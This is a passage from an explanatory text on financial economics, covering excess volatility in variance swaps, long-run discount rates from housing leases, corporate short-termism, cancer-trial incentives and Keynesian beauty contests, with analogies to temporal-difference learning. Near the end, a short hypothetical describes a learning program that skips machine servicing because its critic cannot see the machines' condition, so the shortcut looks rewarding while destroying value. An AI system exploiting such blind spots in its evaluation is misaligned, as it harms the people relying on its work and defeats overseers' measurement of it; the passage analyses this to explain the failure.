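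Giglio and Kelly called this volatility "irreconcilable" with standard models in the 2016 version of *Excess Volatility*. In the abstract of the journal version (2018), they called it "difficult to reconcile", though they still rejected consistency in every market they listed.

### Other explanations for the high ratios

Giglio and Kelly's test would give the wrong answer if its model were wrong, most likely because of a missing factor. Fluctuations in share prices might have a slow component that barely affects the prices of short contracts but matters over two years. With only one factor, the 24-month ratio was 5.61, which shows how much a missing factor can distort it. But moving from two factors to three left the ratio almost unchanged at 2.16. When Giglio and Kelly deliberately omitted a factor in their calculations, they could not get a ratio much above 1 while the remaining factor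 explained more than 99% of the price variation.

Deviations might also fade more slowly than a fixed percentage per month. In simulations with this kind of long memory, a two-factor test sometimes gave ratios near 3 even though every price was correct. Adding a third factor brought them down to between 1 and 1.2, whereas the ratios in actual markets stayed high with more factors. Simulations in which the speed of decay depended on the current level gave ratios no higher than about 1.5. Errors in recorded prices would have to be seven times the gap between buying and selling prices to explain the variance swap results.

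Giglio and Kelly then tested whether a trader could have made money from the differences. Each month, the strategy used only past data to estimate what a long swap should cost. If the swap was too cheap, the trader bought it and sold a matching set of shorter swaps, and if it was too expensive, the trader did the reverse. Across twelve versions of the strategy, the *Sharpe ratio* (the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns) averaged 1.28 and ranged from 0.50 to 1.96. The long-run ratio for the American stock market is roughly 0.4. The same strategy earned nothing in simulated markets where prices were correct but the trader's model was wrong.

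One version, scaled to be about as volatile as the stock market, returned 23% a year. Standard risk factors explained only about two percentage points of that return. Some other risk may explain the rest, and dealers with limited capital could also push long-term prices away from the levels other investors think are right.

Trading costs would have prevented most investors from collecting these returns. Trading variance swaps typically costs 1% to 2% of the position. With monthly trading, a cost of 1% reduced the average Sharpe ratio to −0.02, and a cost of 2% reduced it to −1.33. Holding each position for three or six months left a ratio above 0.5 even at the higher cost, but kept the trader's money at risk for longer. These obstacles could allow a real mispricing to persist.

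### How a small forecasting error grows with maturity

Giglio and Kelly offer extrapolation as one possible cause. Suppose $x$ really returns to a fixed average $\mu$, but investors think the average has moved part of the way towards the latest value, to $\mu + \theta(x_t - \mu)$. Their price for a payoff in $n$ months responds to a change in $x_t$ by

$$(1-\theta)\rho^n + \theta$$

instead of $\rho^n$. The first term fades with distance, but the second never does.

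With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\theta = 0.2$, the one-month price responds by 0.84 instead of 0.80, which is only 5% too much. The price of a payoff twelve months away responds by 0.25 instead of 0.07. A 24-month swap, which pays the sum of 24 monthly amounts, responds twice as strongly as it should. The variance ratio for that swap would be about 2.2, close to the figure from the market. A ratio of 2.2 corresponds to an excess response of only 48%, rather than 100%, because the test estimates persistence from short-maturity prices, which are slightly distorted too.

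In their data, persistence estimates from longer contracts were higher than those from short ones. Investors priced the same disturbance as if it would last longer when they looked further ahead. Jeremy Stein found a similar pattern in 1989, when he compared one-year options on the S&P 100 with the actual persistence of volatility. The later test's main improvement is that it allows for changes in the discount rate, which Stein's did not.

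Surveys offer more direct evidence on beliefs. If share prices rose only because investors accepted lower returns, there would be no reason for high prices to coincide with overestimates of company earnings. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) built an index of expected long-term earnings growth for companies in the S&P 500. When the index was high, later earnings tended to fall short of expectations and later returns were low, both for the whole market and for individual firms. They argue that good news makes investors too optimistic about growth, and that prices fall back as the growth fails to appear.

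An earlier version, *Expectations of Fundamentals and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020), put the survey forecasts into a standard formula for discounting dividends and held discount rates constant. This could explain a significant part of the excess volatility and of the predictability of returns. The forecasts were too optimistic after good news, especially at long horizons, which matches the pattern in swaps.

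These results count against Cochrane's interpretation, but they don't rule it out. The people who answer surveys may not be the ones who set prices, and discount rates could change at the same time as beliefs. The swap evidence does allow for discount rates, but it reveals beliefs only indirectly. Both methods find too strong a response at long horizons, and because they are so different, together they make overreaction more plausible than either would alone.

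### The case that share prices are not too volatile

Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2024), in *There is No Excess Volatility Puzzle*, dispute the original finding about shares. They argue that investors may have had good reason to keep revising their expectations of dividends in the distant future, and that even small revisions should move prices a lot.

They start from the ratio of dividends per share to total consumer spending, $D/C$, which has drifted downwards since 1929 with no obvious level to settle at. Part of the decline occurs because someone who holds a share index does not buy the new shares that companies issue, so her fraction of the market shrinks over the decades. An investor in 1950 could not have known how far the ratio would fall.

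In their model, investors expect $D/C$ to move gradually towards a long-run level $X_t$, which changes as news arrives. The share price relative to consumption is

$$\frac{P_t}{C_t} = \gamma_D\left(\frac{D_t}{C_t} - X_t\right) + \gamma_X X_t + \phi,$$

where $\phi$ is a constant adjustment for risk. The coefficient $\gamma_X$ is the price of a claim to all future consumption, measured in years of current consumption. Atkeson and colleagues take it to be 80, which implies a low discount rate. They estimate that about 95% of any gap between $D/C$ and $X$ remains after a year, and this makes $\gamma_D$ about 15. If current dividends stay the same, each unit of change in $X$ therefore moves the price by $80 - 15 = 65$ units. With $\gamma_X$ at 20, it would move the price by only about 10.5, and explaining the same prices would take revisions six times as large.

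Because they choose $X$ each year to make the formula reproduce the actual share price, the perfect fit is not evidence for the model. The evidence is that $X$'s yearly changes average close to zero and are nearly uncorrelated, as real news should be, and that the gap between $X$ and $D/C$ predicts later dividends. The model implies that about 43% of the gap should close within ten years, and regressions at horizons of up to 15 years come close to the implied values. Until about 1990, prices implied that dividends would fall relative to consumption, and they did. From then on, prices implied a rise, which roughly occurred after 2000.

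This is a serious argument, though a century contains only about six separate periods of 15 years. $X$ and the estimated speed at which the gap should close also come from the same prices. The conclusion depends on the discount rate, too. In a second model, closer to those most economists use, Atkeson and colleagues find no puzzle if the normal ratio of price to dividends is 45 or more, as in recent years, but they do find one if it is 20 or 25, as it was early in the last century.

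Atkeson and colleagues first answered Shiller's question by writing in their abstract that prices do not move too much, but in the revised version they softened this to "not necessarily". Their follow-up, *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices* (Atkeson, Perri and Heathcote, 2026), traces the whole dispute to forecasts of returns in the distant future.

The reason follows from the Campbell–Shiller identity. Shiller's fundamental price uses the same expected dividends as the actual price but a constant return $\bar r$. The dividends therefore cancel when we subtract one from the other:

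$$\log(\text{fundamental price}) - \log(\text{price}) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\rho^{\,j-1}\left(E_t[r_{t+j}] - \bar r\right),$$

where $\rho$ is now the identity's constant of about 0.96. Suppose the expected return this year is one percentage point above average, and a fraction $q$ of that excess survives each year. The price is then below the fundamental by $1/(1-0.96q)$ per cent. This is 1.9% if $q$ is 0.5, about 10% if $q$ is 0.94, and about 20% if $q$ is 0.99. Next year's return is equally predictable in all three cases. Atkeson and colleagues accordingly find that the persistence of expected returns matters much more for excess volatility than how well anyone can predict returns in the short run. A century of annual data does not pin that persistence down.

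The original puzzle about shares remains unsettled. The results for swaps and options don't depend on this dispute, because those contracts expire on known dates and can be tested without forecasting dividends a century ahead. But shares trade in a different market, so a high variance ratio for two-year swaps does not prove that investors overreact to news about dividends decades away.

### Investors who learn from their returns

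Nicholas Barberis and Lawrence Jin model an investor as a reinforcement learner who combines two methods of choosing how much to hold in shares. One method uses a model of returns, and the other is Q-learning, a form of TD learning that keeps a value for each possible action and updates the value of the action taken. The investor buys more shares after good returns and is still influenced by returns from long ago. This offers a reason why investors extrapolate from past returns, but the model takes returns as given, so it explains one investor's demand for shares and not how volatile the market price becomes.

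Volatility arises when learning affects the price. A small example shows how. Suppose a share always pays a dividend of 1, and investors require a return of 5%. They have to learn how fast the price grows. If they expect it to be multiplied by $g$ next year, they will pay

$$P = \frac{1 + gP}{1.05} = \frac{1}{1.05 - g}.$$

The correct belief is $g = 1$, which gives a price of 20. Each year they move $g$ by 2% of the gap between the growth they just saw and the growth they expected.

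If their belief slips to 1.01 for one year, the price rises to 25. Investors see growth of 25% and raise $g$ to about 1.015, which pushes the price to 28.4. They take that rise as evidence of growth too. The price peaks at about 32 in the fifth year, 60% above the fundamental value, even though dividends never changed. It then drifts back because growth falls short of what investors expect. These investors made only a slight initial error and learned slowly, but their own beliefs largely produced the data they learned from.

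The learning rule is quite ordinary, and the overvaluation comes from the feedback between beliefs and prices. If the same investors were too few to affect the price, they would see no growth, and their belief would return to 1 without a boom.

### What carries over to a single TD learner

The market evidence points mainly to overreaction at long maturities, the opposite of neglect. This does not imply that a TD learner overreacts too. Its variance ratio is below 1 during the propagation delay and equals 1 once an exact table has converged, when the values satisfy the consistency condition that Giglio and Kelly tested.

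A speculative value learner would remove this mispricing. Under risk-neutral odds, prices are consistent when a 24-month forward price equals the expected price, one month later, of the same contract with 23 months left. This is a Bellman equation with no reward before expiry. Someone who cared only about next month's price, and forecast it correctly, would refuse to pay more than that forecast. The trading strategy's profits were the residuals of this equation that the market had left uncorrected. Traders leave residuals alone when correcting them costs 1% or 2%, but a TD learner has no such trading cost when it updates a table.

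Chaining one-step estimates can make a learner neglect distant consequences when it can't see the whole state. Suppose a monthly quantity is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. Half of any deviation in the fast part survives each month, and 95% in the slow part. A learner that sees only the sum, and values it with a single weight, finds that on average 72.5% of a deviation survives one month. Chaining that estimate implies that $0.725^{12}$, or 2%, survives a year, but the correct figure is 27% because the slow part lasts. A learner trained on year-ahead outcomes would find the 27% directly, even if it saw only the sum. If a market priced the year-ahead contract correctly, a one-factor variance ratio would wrongly indicate "overreaction" because the one-factor model leaves out the second part.

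Extrapolation has a counterpart in machine learning. A network whose features make a temporary change look permanent will overvalue distant rewards after good news and undervalue them after bad news. The feedback loop carries over only if the learner chooses its own actions or other learners respond to it.

Designers could use the variance-ratio test on a learner that keeps separate values for rewards at different distances. The test doesn't require true values, only enough situations to see how the long-distance estimates vary with the short-distance ones. A ratio far from 1 would show that the estimates are inconsistent, but a learner whose data contain no final outcomes could still have a ratio of 1.

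## Short-termism among investors and managers

The variance-ratio test that Giglio and Kelly applied to swaps and options can't detect one kind of neglect. If investors take an extra 6% off a payoff for every year they have to wait, short-term prices already include that cut. The test can't distinguish it from payoffs that fade faster, so the ratio is still 1. Economists call this extra discounting short-termism and look for it in other ways.

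"Short-termism" covers two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that prices give distant payoffs less weight than interest rates and risk justify. The second is that people judged by prices, above all company managers, give up distant value to look better now.

### Estimating excess discounting from share prices

Miles (1992), in *Testing for short termism in the UK stock market*, studied 477 British companies in the 1980s. He added one parameter, $x$, to the standard pricing equation:

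$$P_j = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{x^k\,E[D_{j,k}]}{(1+r_k+\pi_j)^k} + \frac{x^N\,E[P_{j,N}]}{(1+r_N+\pi_j)^N}.$$

Here $D_{j,k}$ is company $j$'s dividend $k$ years ahead, $P_{j,N}$ is its share price at the end of the period, $r_k$ is the safe interest rate for that maturity, and $\pi_j$ is the extra return investors require for the company's risk. The factor $x^k$ corresponds to the weight $w(k)$ in the test for neglect, so an $x$ below 1 means excess discounting.

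Because nobody recorded what investors expected in 1984, Miles used the dividends and prices that followed, keeping only the part that could have been predicted from earlier dividends, earnings and prices. He estimated each company's risk premium from its debt and its beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market.

From 1980 to 1982, $x$ was close to 1. In each year from 1983 to 1988, it was between 0.84 and 0.93. When $x$ is 0.90, the market undervalues a payoff six months away by 5% and one five years away by 41%. In a second version, Miles allowed different rates for near and distant payoffs, and found that investors discounted payoffs more than five years away at about twice the rate.

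In *The Short Long*, Haldane and Davies (2011) applied the method to 624 American and British companies. They estimated $x$ at 1.001 for 1985–1994 and 0.938 for 1995–2004, and in the second decade it was below 1 in all seven industries. They concluded that investors discounted payoffs by an extra 5% to 10% a year, and that the problem was growing.

They also showed how much this could distort investment. Suppose two projects cost $60 each. The first pays $28 a year in years six to ten, and the second pays $16 a year in years one to five. At a discount rate of 8.5%, the first is worth $73 and the second $63. With $x = 0.95$, the first is worth $49 and the second $55, so an investor would rank them in the wrong order and reject both.

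### Myopia or a missing risk premium

Dividing by $(1+r+\pi)^k$ and multiplying by $x^k$ is the same as discounting at a gross rate of $(1+r+\pi)/x$. If the proper rate is 10% and $x$ is 0.94, investors price shares as though they required 17%. The extra seven points could reflect myopia or a risk premium that the formula for $\pi_j$ leaves out. Miles's formula has no constant term to capture a general premium for owning shares, so any such premium lowers the estimate of $x$.

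Some of Miles's results suggest that something like this happened. Once he allowed $x$ to differ from 1, investors appeared to require *lower* returns from companies with higher betas. He suggested that shares might protect against inflation, but the result could also mean that the risk formula was wrong. His predictors of future dividends and prices also failed a formal validity test, though he argued that the resulting bias was small.

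He had a better answer to the suggestion that investors in the 1980s were lucky. Luck would make $x$ lowest in the years before the largest gains. But $x$ was near 1 at the start of the decade, after which prices grew by 17% to 19% a year, and well below 1 in 1987, after which they grew by about 8%. He concluded only that anyone who denies short-termism has something to explain. In the abstract of the published version, Miles (1993), he offers one such explanation, that risk premia rise with the horizon.

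The two studies also disagree. Miles found strong excess discounting in Britain from 1983 to 1988, while Haldane and Davies found none in their first decade, which covers four of the same six years. Most of the companies Haldane and Davies studied were American, which may account for the difference. Their separate estimates for the 20 years average 0.9935, which would be little cause for concern. The evidence for rising myopia comes from the later years.

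Other researchers reached mixed conclusions about Britain. Cuthbertson, Hayes and Nitzsche (1997) found signs of short-termism even when they let discount rates vary over time. Black and Fraser (2000), in *International Comparisons on Stock Market Short‐termism*, compared five countries and at first found British investors especially short-sighted, but suggested that this might be "more apparent than real" because those investors are very sensitive to uncertainty about future cash flows. The IEA's *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?* objects that Haldane and Davies assume savers require the same interest rate over all periods. Haldane and Davies let the safe rate vary with maturity, but they hold each company's risk premium constant, so a version of the objection applies to the premium.

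### What buyers pay for rent a century away

Housing offers a more direct test. In England and Wales, most buyers of flats get a lease, which gives them the home for a fixed number of years. A freehold lasts for ever. If two flats are otherwise identical, the difference in price is what buyers will pay today for all the rent after the lease ends. With a constant discount rate $r$ and rents that grow at rate $g$, a lease of $T$ years should cost less than a freehold by a fraction

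$$e^{-(r-g)T}.$$

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared nearly 1.4 million sales of flats between 2004 and 2013. They estimated that housing returns at least 6.5% a year and that rents grow by 0.7%, which gives a net rate of 5.8%. The table compares the discounts they found with those implied by that rate, using the midpoint of each band.

| Years left on the lease | Observed discount | Discount at a net rate of 5.8% | Net rate that fits |
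|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 125–149 | 8% | Under 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 150–300 | 3% | Practically 0 | 1.6% |
| Over 700 | 0 | 0 | – |

In Singapore, leases with 96 to 100 years left sold for about 12% less than freeholds. Giglio and colleagues concluded that buyers discount payoffs more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year. They don't call this a mistake, because people may reasonably require a lower return on very distant rent than on next year's.

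Most of these buyers will own the flat for a few decades at most. A person who buys a 110-year lease and sells after ten years cares about the rent in year 105 only because the next buyer will pay for it. The value of that rent has to pass through many resales, just as the value of a distant reward has to pass through a TD learner's chain of estimates. If each buyer ignored the years after she sold, a 100-year lease would cost as much as a freehold.

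The result depends on the flats being alike. Giglio and colleagues found that rents did not vary systematically with lease length, and that controlling for the original lease length made little difference. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, reproduced the basic discounts using public records, but the relationship vanished when they controlled for the original lease terms or compared flats in the same building. The price gap may therefore partly reflect differences between buildings or contracts.

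In *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2024) avoided this problem by following about 126,000 flats whose owners extended the lease, usually by 90 years, and comparing them with similar flats nearby whose leases stayed the same. A typical flat had 157 years left at the time of sale, instead of the 67 it would have had without the extension. At a net rate of 5.8%, the extension should have raised the price by only 2%. Flats sold a year after extension had gained about 10%, which fits a rate of 3.5%. Rents and renovations were similar in both groups, so differences in quality do not explain the gain.

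Their estimated net rate was about 5.3% in the early 2000s and 2.8% in 2023, and Bäcker-Peral and colleagues later put it at 2.7% for 2024. At 5.3%, rent due after the first 100 years makes up 0.5% of a freehold's value, compared with 6% at 2.8%. How much buyers value the very distant future therefore varies a lot over time. In *The Time Value of Housing*, Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt (2017) studied leases sold before 1993 and found that rates fell with maturity, to around 3% at 100 years. None of these results suggests that buyers neglect distant rent, though a low rate for housing need not apply to shares.

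### The price of the next few dividends

Short-sighted stock investors would pay too much for near dividends and too little for distant ones, so near dividends would earn lower returns. Van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2010), in *On the Timing and Pricing of Dividends*, tested this by working out what investors pay for the next few years of dividends alone.

They used options, which give the right to buy the share index (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price on a fixed date. Suppose the index is at 1,000. An investor buys the index, buys a put for 60.2 and sells a call for 60, both with a fixed price of 1,000 in a year's time. Whatever happens to the index, she will end the year with 1,000 and collect the year's dividends. The package costs 1,000.2. At an interest rate of 2%, a guaranteed 1,000 in a year's time costs 980.2 today. The remaining 20 is the price of the dividends.

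From 1996 to 2009, claims on near-term dividends returned 1.16% a month, compared with 0.56% for the whole index. Investors apparently discounted near-term dividends more heavily than distant ones, the reverse of short-termism. The near-term claims were also much more volatile, and after an adjustment for market risk, their extra return of about 9% a year was not statistically significant.

The method magnifies small errors. If one of the recorded prices in the example is off by 1, or 0.1% of the index, the dividends appear to be worth 19 or 21, an error of 5%. Such errors inflate average returns even when they average zero. Suppose the true price never changes, but each month's recorded price is 10% too high or 10% too low with equal probability. The average recorded return is then 1% a month.

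Boguth, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *The Term Structure of Equity Risk Premia*, looked for this noise and found that it mattered. In their estimates, near dividends returned 0.88% a month and the index 0.87%. Average logarithmic returns, which such errors don't inflate, were 0.43% and 0.77%. (Real volatility also lowers logarithmic returns, so noise doesn't account for that whole gap.)

The dispute has continued. Bansal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in a paper with the same main title, argued that short samples contain too many recessions, and that the dividend data are consistent with risk premia that rise with maturity. Golez and Jackwerth used a longer history of options and found that premia were, on average, roughly equal across maturities. Baele, Driessen and Jankauskas (2026), in *The Implied Equity Term Structure*, used share prices instead of returns. They forecast the cash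 flows of American companies from 1980 to 2024 and looked for the curve of discount rates that best explained those prices. They could estimate rates for both near and distant cash flows because some companies earn their money later than others.

Baele and colleagues estimate that the risk premium rises steeply with the time until cash flows arrive. It is 8.3% for cash flows 15 years away, 7.5 points higher than for those five years away. The curve is flat or falls for companies that are cheap relative to their assets or have poor credit ratings. Its level depends heavily on the growth rate that Baele and colleagues assume for the distant future, and its slope can reverse if unusual profits last much longer than they estimate.

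Short-sighted investors would produce a rising curve, but standard theories of risk also predict one. Miles acknowledged the same ambiguity. Share prices may underweight distant payoffs, but the evidence does not establish this, and the leases give a reason to doubt that people who plan to resell must ignore what comes later.

### How correct prices can make managers short-sighted

Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that managers may sacrifice long-run value even when investors make no mistakes. In his model, investors see a company's profit but not how its manager achieved it. High profit partly reflects luck and partly reflects lasting earning power, so it raises the share price. The manager can increase today's profit in ways that reduce later profit, such as postponing maintenance or cutting research.

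An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose investors know that, on average, a tenth of any surprise in profit will last for ever. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra £1 million a year is worth £20 million, so a surprise of £1 million raises the company's market value by £2 million. The manager can add $b$ million to this year's profit, at a net cost to the company's true value of $0.025b^2$ million. She gives a weight of 0.2 to the market value and 0.8 to the true value, so her gain is

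$$0.2 \times 2b - 0.8 \times 0.025b^2 = 0.4b - 0.02b^2.$$

She does best with $b = 10$, which destroys £2.5 million of true value.

Investors can work this out too. They expect her to add £10 million, so they subtract it from the reported profit and allow for next year's costs. As a result, the price is right. If she stopped, investors couldn't tell, so they would still subtract the £10 million. They would take the shortfall as bad news and cut the market value by £20 million. By her own weights, she would lose 4 and gain 2, so she carries on. She would be better off if she could prove that she had stopped.

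Better information about the company can make matters worse. If a fifth of every surprise lasted instead of a tenth, investors would respond twice as strongly to profits. The manager would then add £20 million and destroy £10 million. The price in this example omits nothing, so a researcher who estimated $x$ would find 1. The damage occurs because the manager can manipulate the profits that investors use as a signal.

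### Do managers cut investment?

Many managers say they favour the short term. Haldane and Davies cite a 2005 survey of 401 executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal, in which more than three quarters said they would give up economic value to smooth earnings. Managers said that, to satisfy investors, they would reject a worthwhile project if it took quarterly earnings below what analysts expected. An earlier survey, by James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, found that chief executives discounted future cash flows at around 12%, well above the average return shareholders had earned. These answers support the second claim, although managers may act differently when the project is real.

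John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared investment by American companies listed on the stock market with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industry, assuming that private owners put less pressure on managers to produce quick results. From 2001 to 2011, private companies invested roughly 7% of their assets a year, and listed ones roughly 4%. Private companies also responded much more strongly to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts.

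The comparison depends on how well the companies are matched, since companies choose whether to list. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns, which cover a more representative set of companies, and found instead that listed companies invested more overall, particularly in research. Companies also shifted more of their investment towards research after they listed, and cut it when they went private. These findings make it hard to conclude that the stock market reduces long-term investment in general.

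Research spending reduces this year's profit, so cutting it can help a company meet analysts' profit forecasts. Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) compares companies that only just met these forecasts with companies that only just missed them. The two groups should be nearly identical, but research spending grew a few percentage points less at those that just met them, and they went on to innovate less. Managers whose companies just missed were paid less.

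Terry then built a model of the whole economy, in which pressure to hit targets slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%. However, it raises the value of companies by about 1%, because targets also stop managers from spending on projects that mainly benefit themselves. Shareholders may be right to want the targets, and the loss falls mostly on others who would have learned from the research that companies didn't do.

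Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism is a large problem. He points out that critics have accused American companies of it since around 1980, so its cost should have appeared in their profits by now, but profits have been high. This is good evidence against myopia that keeps getting worse, but weaker evidence against the kind Stein describes, which lowers profits by a steady amount without making them decline over time. Kaplan's other argument is stronger. If listed companies rejected good long-term projects, venture capital and private equity funds could take them up and earn exceptional returns, which they have not consistently done. The cost of holding a long-term investment may deter some of these funds, but they can usually wait for years.

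Mark Roe adds that the pattern across countries doesn't fit the claim that stock markets cause short-termism. Investment in buildings and equipment has also weakened in rich countries where stock markets have less influence, while American spending on research has risen. Investors have also given very high valuations to technology companies whose profits were far off. Kaplan's and Roe's arguments limit how large the overall damage can be, but they are too coarse to rule out the distortion that Terry found near earnings targets.

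### Cancer trials

Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied cancer drugs, where they could measure how long research takes to pay off. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly when patients have little time left, but it must run much longer when most would survive for many years anyway. One company-funded trial in advanced prostate cancer followed patients for about 13 months, while a trial in early prostate cancer, funded by the American government, needed about nine years.

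Budish and colleagues linked a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for patients with each type and stage of cancer. They used survival without the new drug to estimate how long a trial would have to last. After adjusting for the number of patients, they found that a ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with roughly 9% less research. There were about twice as many trials for cancers that had spread through the body as for cancers still in one place, and only a few hundred trials of ways to prevent cancer.

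The decline was steeper for company-funded trials than for publicly funded ones. This suggests that medical need and scientific opportunity, which might make research more useful for the sickest patients, are not the whole explanation.

Both short-sighted companies and the patent system would produce this pattern. An American patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, and companies usually apply before trials begin. Suppose two drugs would benefit patients equally in each year they are on sale, but one needs five years of trials and the other needs 15. The first company can sell under patent for 15 years and the second for five. At a discount rate of 5%, the slower drug's protected sales are worth 26% as much as the faster drug's. Patients benefit long after the patent ends, so for society the slower drug is worth 61% as much. American law can extend a patent by up to five years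 to make up for delays, but even then the slower drug's protected sales are worth only about 46% as much as the faster drug's.

A perfectly patient company would therefore also avoid long trials. Its valuation would pass the weight test, because it gives its own future income the right weight. The problem would be that the rewards stop too early. The shortage of long trials shows that private research favours quick projects, but not how much of this preference is due to impatience.

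Blood cancers provided a further test. For leukaemia and similar diseases, regulators have long accepted early signs of success in the blood and bone marrow, known as surrogate endpoints, so companies need not always wait for survival results. In these cancers, the tendency to avoid patients with better prospects was largely absent. With a good early indicator, companies invested in treatments whose final benefits were still many years away.

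Budish and colleagues used this difference to estimate that slow trials in other cancers led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among American patients diagnosed in a single year, worth \$89 billion at \$100,000 per year of life. The estimate depends on assumptions about how far extra research would lengthen lives, and it assumes that other cancers have equally good early indicators.

### Reliable intermediate estimates

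A surrogate endpoint works much like the next-state estimate in TD learning. A company can act on a patient's blood count after a few months because it knows from past patients how blood counts relate to survival. Similarly, a reliable intermediate estimate lengthens a learner's effective horizon because the learner can compare actions without waiting for the final outcome each time.

Early approval differs from an intermediate estimate in that it changes what the company earns, by bringing income forward and leaving more time on its patent. An intermediate estimate gives the learner information about its reward sooner, but doesn't change the reward or the discount factor.

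The estimate also has to remain tied to outcomes. In 2008 American regulators gave early approval to the drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the regulators withdrew the approval in 2011. (Researchers can reduce this risk by combining several early measures into a surrogate index.)

Stein's economic model suggests a different danger for a system that learns how to act from a critic, though this is an inference that these studies didn't test. Suppose a program can service a machine or skip the service, and skipping saves 5 now. The machine is then worth 100 if serviced and 80 if not, but the critic's inputs don't show whether it was serviced. If the program services half the machines, the critic values every machine at 90, which is right on average. Skipping therefore always appears to gain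 5, although it really loses 15.

As the program skips more often, the critic's estimate of a machine's value falls towards 80. The estimate stays right on average, but skipping still looks better by 5. Training the critic more won't help, just as more data could not correct the values for the shared checkout page. The program would learn to service the machines if the critic's input included their condition, or if the program's own training credit included the later rewards. Servicing would then be valued at 100 and skipping at 85.

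## Beauty contests and guesses about other people's guesses

The investors in Stein's model all saw the same profit figures, but real investors know different things, and one who plans to resell has to guess what the next buyer will believe. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The reader whose picks come closest to the average choice wins, so a sensible competitor tries to predict the other readers' picks instead of following her own taste. Those picks may differ from the faces most people find prettiest, because the other readers are also trying to guess the average. Economists now call any situation in which each person gains by predicting the average opinion, rather than the underlying fact,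 a *beauty contest*.

Keynes did not think such investors were foolish. If you believe an investment is worth 30, but expect the market to value it at 20 in three months, it makes no sense to pay 25 for it now. He also considered the objection that patient investors could profit by looking only at long-term prospects. He replied that they need larger reserves to withstand price swings, can't safely borrow as much, and look rash to the committees that manage most funds.

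### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran a version of the contest as an experiment. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins about $13. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If they all work that out and choose 33, the best choice is 22. Continuing the argument leads to 0, the only number that everyone could choose without anyone wanting to change.

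Sixty-seven people played this version in four groups. In the first round the average choice was 36.73, so the best choice was about 25, and anyone who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. Nobody chose 0. Many choices clustered around 33 and 22, and at most a tenth of the players reasoned three or more steps ahead.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after every one. The groups' median choices fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. They fell because the previous round's average kept falling, not because the players reasoned more deeply. The most common choice stayed about two steps below that average.

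A TD learner finds distant values in much the same way. A player who names two-thirds of the last average makes a one-step update with no reward and a discount factor of ⅔. Repeating this update leads to 0 even if nobody thinks far ahead. In Keynes's contest, as Nagel points out, the factor is 1 instead of ⅔. Any number that everyone chooses is then an equilibrium, so repetition need not lead the group to any particular number.

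### Averages of averages

These players stopped reasoning after a step or two, but Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) show in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* that even traders who reason perfectly can misprice assets.

Suppose an asset will pay an amount $\theta$. All traders know a public forecast $y$. Each trader $i$ also has a private estimate $x_i$, which equals $\theta$ plus an independent error. Her best forecast is a weighted average of the two:

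$$E_i[\theta] = (1-\mu)\,y + \mu\,x_i.$$

The weight $\mu$ depends on the precision of each source, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. If the private estimates are four times as precise as the public forecast, $\mu$ is 0.8. With many traders, the private errors cancel, so the average forecast is

$$\bar E[\theta] = (1-\mu)\,y + \mu\,\theta.$$

Now suppose trader $i$ has to forecast this average. She knows $y$ and $\mu$, so she only has to replace $\theta$ by her own forecast of it:

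$$E_i\big[\bar E[\theta]\big] = (1-\mu)\,y + \mu\,E_i[\theta] = (1-\mu^2)\,y + \mu^2 x_i.$$

Averaging over traders turns $x_i$ into $\theta$ again. Every further round multiplies the weight on $\theta$ by $\mu$, and after $n$ rounds

$$\bar E^{\,n}[\theta] = (1-\mu^n)\,y + \mu^n\,\theta.$$

For example, let the public forecast be 100 and $\mu$ be 0.8. A trader whose private estimate is 115 expects a payoff of 112. But she expects the average forecast to be only 109.6, because she knows the others will also pull their private estimates towards 100.

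One person's forecasts don't shrink like this, because her best forecast of her own forecast tomorrow is her forecast today. Economists call this the law of iterated expectations. It requires that tomorrow's forecaster know everything that today's forecaster knows. The average forecast combines the forecasts of people who don't know each other's private estimates, so the law doesn't hold for it.

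### Each resale loses information

If traders buy only to resell at the next date, today's price is the average forecast of the next price, ignoring payment for risk. The next price is the average forecast of the one after it. So $n$ is the number of trading dates left before the payoff, including today's. The table assumes the payoff will actually be 110.

| Trading dates left | Private information in the price | Price |
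|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 108.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 106.4 |
| 5 | 33% | 103.3 |
| 10 | 11% | 101.1 |
| 20 | 1% | 100.1 |

The average trader expects a payoff of 108 throughout, but with ten dates left, the price is only 101.1 and reflects just 11% of the traders' private information about the payoff.

The loss depends on how many times the asset is traded, not on how long it takes to pay. If the first buyers kept the asset until it paid, there would be one round of averaging whether the payoff came next week or in a century. Allen, Morris and Shin explain the loss with a Markov chain of two states, the truth and the public forecast. At each trade, the chain moves from the truth to the public forecast with probability $1-\mu$, and it never moves back. The weight on the truth in the price is the probability that the chain hasn't moved yet.

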